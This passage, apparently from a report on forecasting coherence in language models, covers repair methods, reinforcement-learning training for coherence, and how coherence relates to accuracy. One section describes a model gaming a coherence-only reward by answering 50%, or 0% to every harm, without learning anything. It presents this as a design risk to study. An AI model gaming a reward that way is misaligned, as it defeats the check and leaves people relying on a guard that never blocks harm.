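They therefore tested only a few cheaper versions. One of them repaired each answer using only the question's negation. On questions based on news articles, four rounds had these effects:

| | GPT-4o mini | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation, event and negation | 0.036 | 0.004 |
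| Average violation, set inclusion | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Share of set inclusion checks failed | 10% | 3% |
| Share of conjunction checks failed | 20% | 65% |
| Average violation, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 |

Set inclusion improved even though the method didn't target it. But the answers became less coherent overall and less accurate, so fewer set inclusion violations don't show that forecasts are getting better. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy, or on checks the method hadn't targeted, across the versions they tried.

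This is compatible with the guarantee for projection, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the repaired answers. Suppose a model gives an event 10% and its negation 70%, which implies 30% for the event. Averaging 10% and 30% in log-odds gives about 18%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error for the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.032, while the error for the negation falls from 0.09 to 0.032. The total error falls, but the user asked only the original question, for which the error rose. This would happen often if a model judged negated questions less well than ordinary ones.

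### Training models to be coherent

Training could make a model's answers coherent, so that they don't need correcting afterwards. Andrews and Sarkar suggest, but haven't tested, using their arbitrage profit as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well. A computer can calculate the profit exactly without waiting for outcomes, which is useful for harms that may never come to light. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the output of its own ArbitrageForecaster.

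*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for forecasting in general, and ran the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues before and after training. In the resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, the average set inclusion violation fell by 67% on the arbitrage metric, from 0.010 to 0.003, and by 39% on the frequentist metric. Violations on conjunctions fell by 75% and 42%, respectively.

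Over all ten checks, however, the reductions were only 15% and 4%, and the model became less consistent on events and their negations. The comparison covers one small model and general forecasting questions, but it suggests that practice at forecasting can reduce set inclusion errors when questions are asked separately. That would be more useful than a repair that works only when all the questions are in one prompt.

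Rewarding a model only for coherence would be risky, because it can earn the reward without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to everything passes their checks for negations, paraphrases and expected evidence. It also passes any test of a nested chain. They propose drawing at random from many kinds of check, or having a second system look for checks that the model is likely to fail. In the scanner example, adding "a cybercrime other than ransomware" would expose the constant answer, because the probabilities for ransomware and other cybercrime would add up to 100%, not the 50% given for cybercrime as a whole.

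Even a complete set of checks would allow many coherent but useless answers. A model that gives every harm 0% is coherent, but a guard that relied on it would never block anything. Adding the Brier score to the reward would barely discourage this. If 2% of requests contribute to a crime, always answering 0% scores 0.0200 and always answering 2% scores 0.0196, where lower is better. A logarithmic score would discourage it much more, because it gives an infinite penalty when something given 0% happens.

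According to *Latent Coherence*, the objective in LawZero's proposed training method has only one optimal solution, which is the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' rule. Coherent answers that ignored the data would therefore not be optimal.

### Are coherent models more accurate?

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. This could come partly from memory, since a model that had memorised the stock returns would be both accurate and coherent. Stronger models may also be better at both for unrelated reasons.

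Paleka and colleagues report results for individual checks and compare them with a simple measure of general ability, the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the Brier score. A positive correlation means that models with more violations, or more exam errors, tended to make worse forecasts.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
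|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Set inclusion check | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Exam error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Set inclusion violations were no better than exam errors at predicting which models would forecast well. The conditional probability check was much better. For nested harms, this check would compare the two stated probabilities with the stated conditional share, so it would test how far apart the probabilities are as well as their order. This may be why it predicts accuracy better. However, the study included only a few models, all from 2024.

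A company that already uses one model needs to know whether that model's inconsistent answers are also its inaccurate ones. *Latent Coherence* found that they tended to be. For each of the seven models, the correlation between the size of an inconsistency and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. When the inconsistency was above 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less, although one model had only two inconsistencies above 0.5 and another had only four.

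Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is automatic, because if two answers that should agree are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. An inconsistency is therefore a useful warning even when nobody will ever learn the outcome.

Inconsistency is a poor guide to which answer is correct. On Gemini 3.8 Flash's most inconsistent items, the average over hidden circumstances was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had smaller errors on such items. Over all items, the average was better only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. A company would therefore do better to send inconsistent cases to a person, or look for more evidence, than to apply one rule about which answer to trust.

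### Coherent forecasts that are badly wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, but nearly all of them will be wrong.

Asking a model for quantiles instead of separate probabilities can prevent inconsistencies between severity thresholds. For example, a model might give the numbers of deaths that an epidemic has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of staying below. As long as these numbers rise, the implied probability of exceeding a higher death toll can't be greater than that of exceeding a lower one.

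Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked for forecasts in this form and found that more capable models sometimes did worse. They simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission, and showed about 30 models only the growth phase. The correlation between a model's general capability and the quality of its forecasts was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when growth was linear before the fall. The more capable models detected the exponential trend and raised their upper estimates to follow it, so those estimates were much too high when the trend ended. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the crisis, then gave a median about seven million times the eventual value.

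The Brier score at a single threshold can hide such errors because it reflects only whether the outcome passed that threshold, not how far off the higher estimates were. On forecasts about a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did better by the Brier score (+0.45) but worse by a score that adds up the errors at all thresholds (−0.42). Malware that copies itself from machine to machine can also spread exponentially until someone fixes the flaw it exploits. Forecasts of the damage could look accurate for "at least 100 victims" and be far too high for "at least a million" without violating set inclusion.
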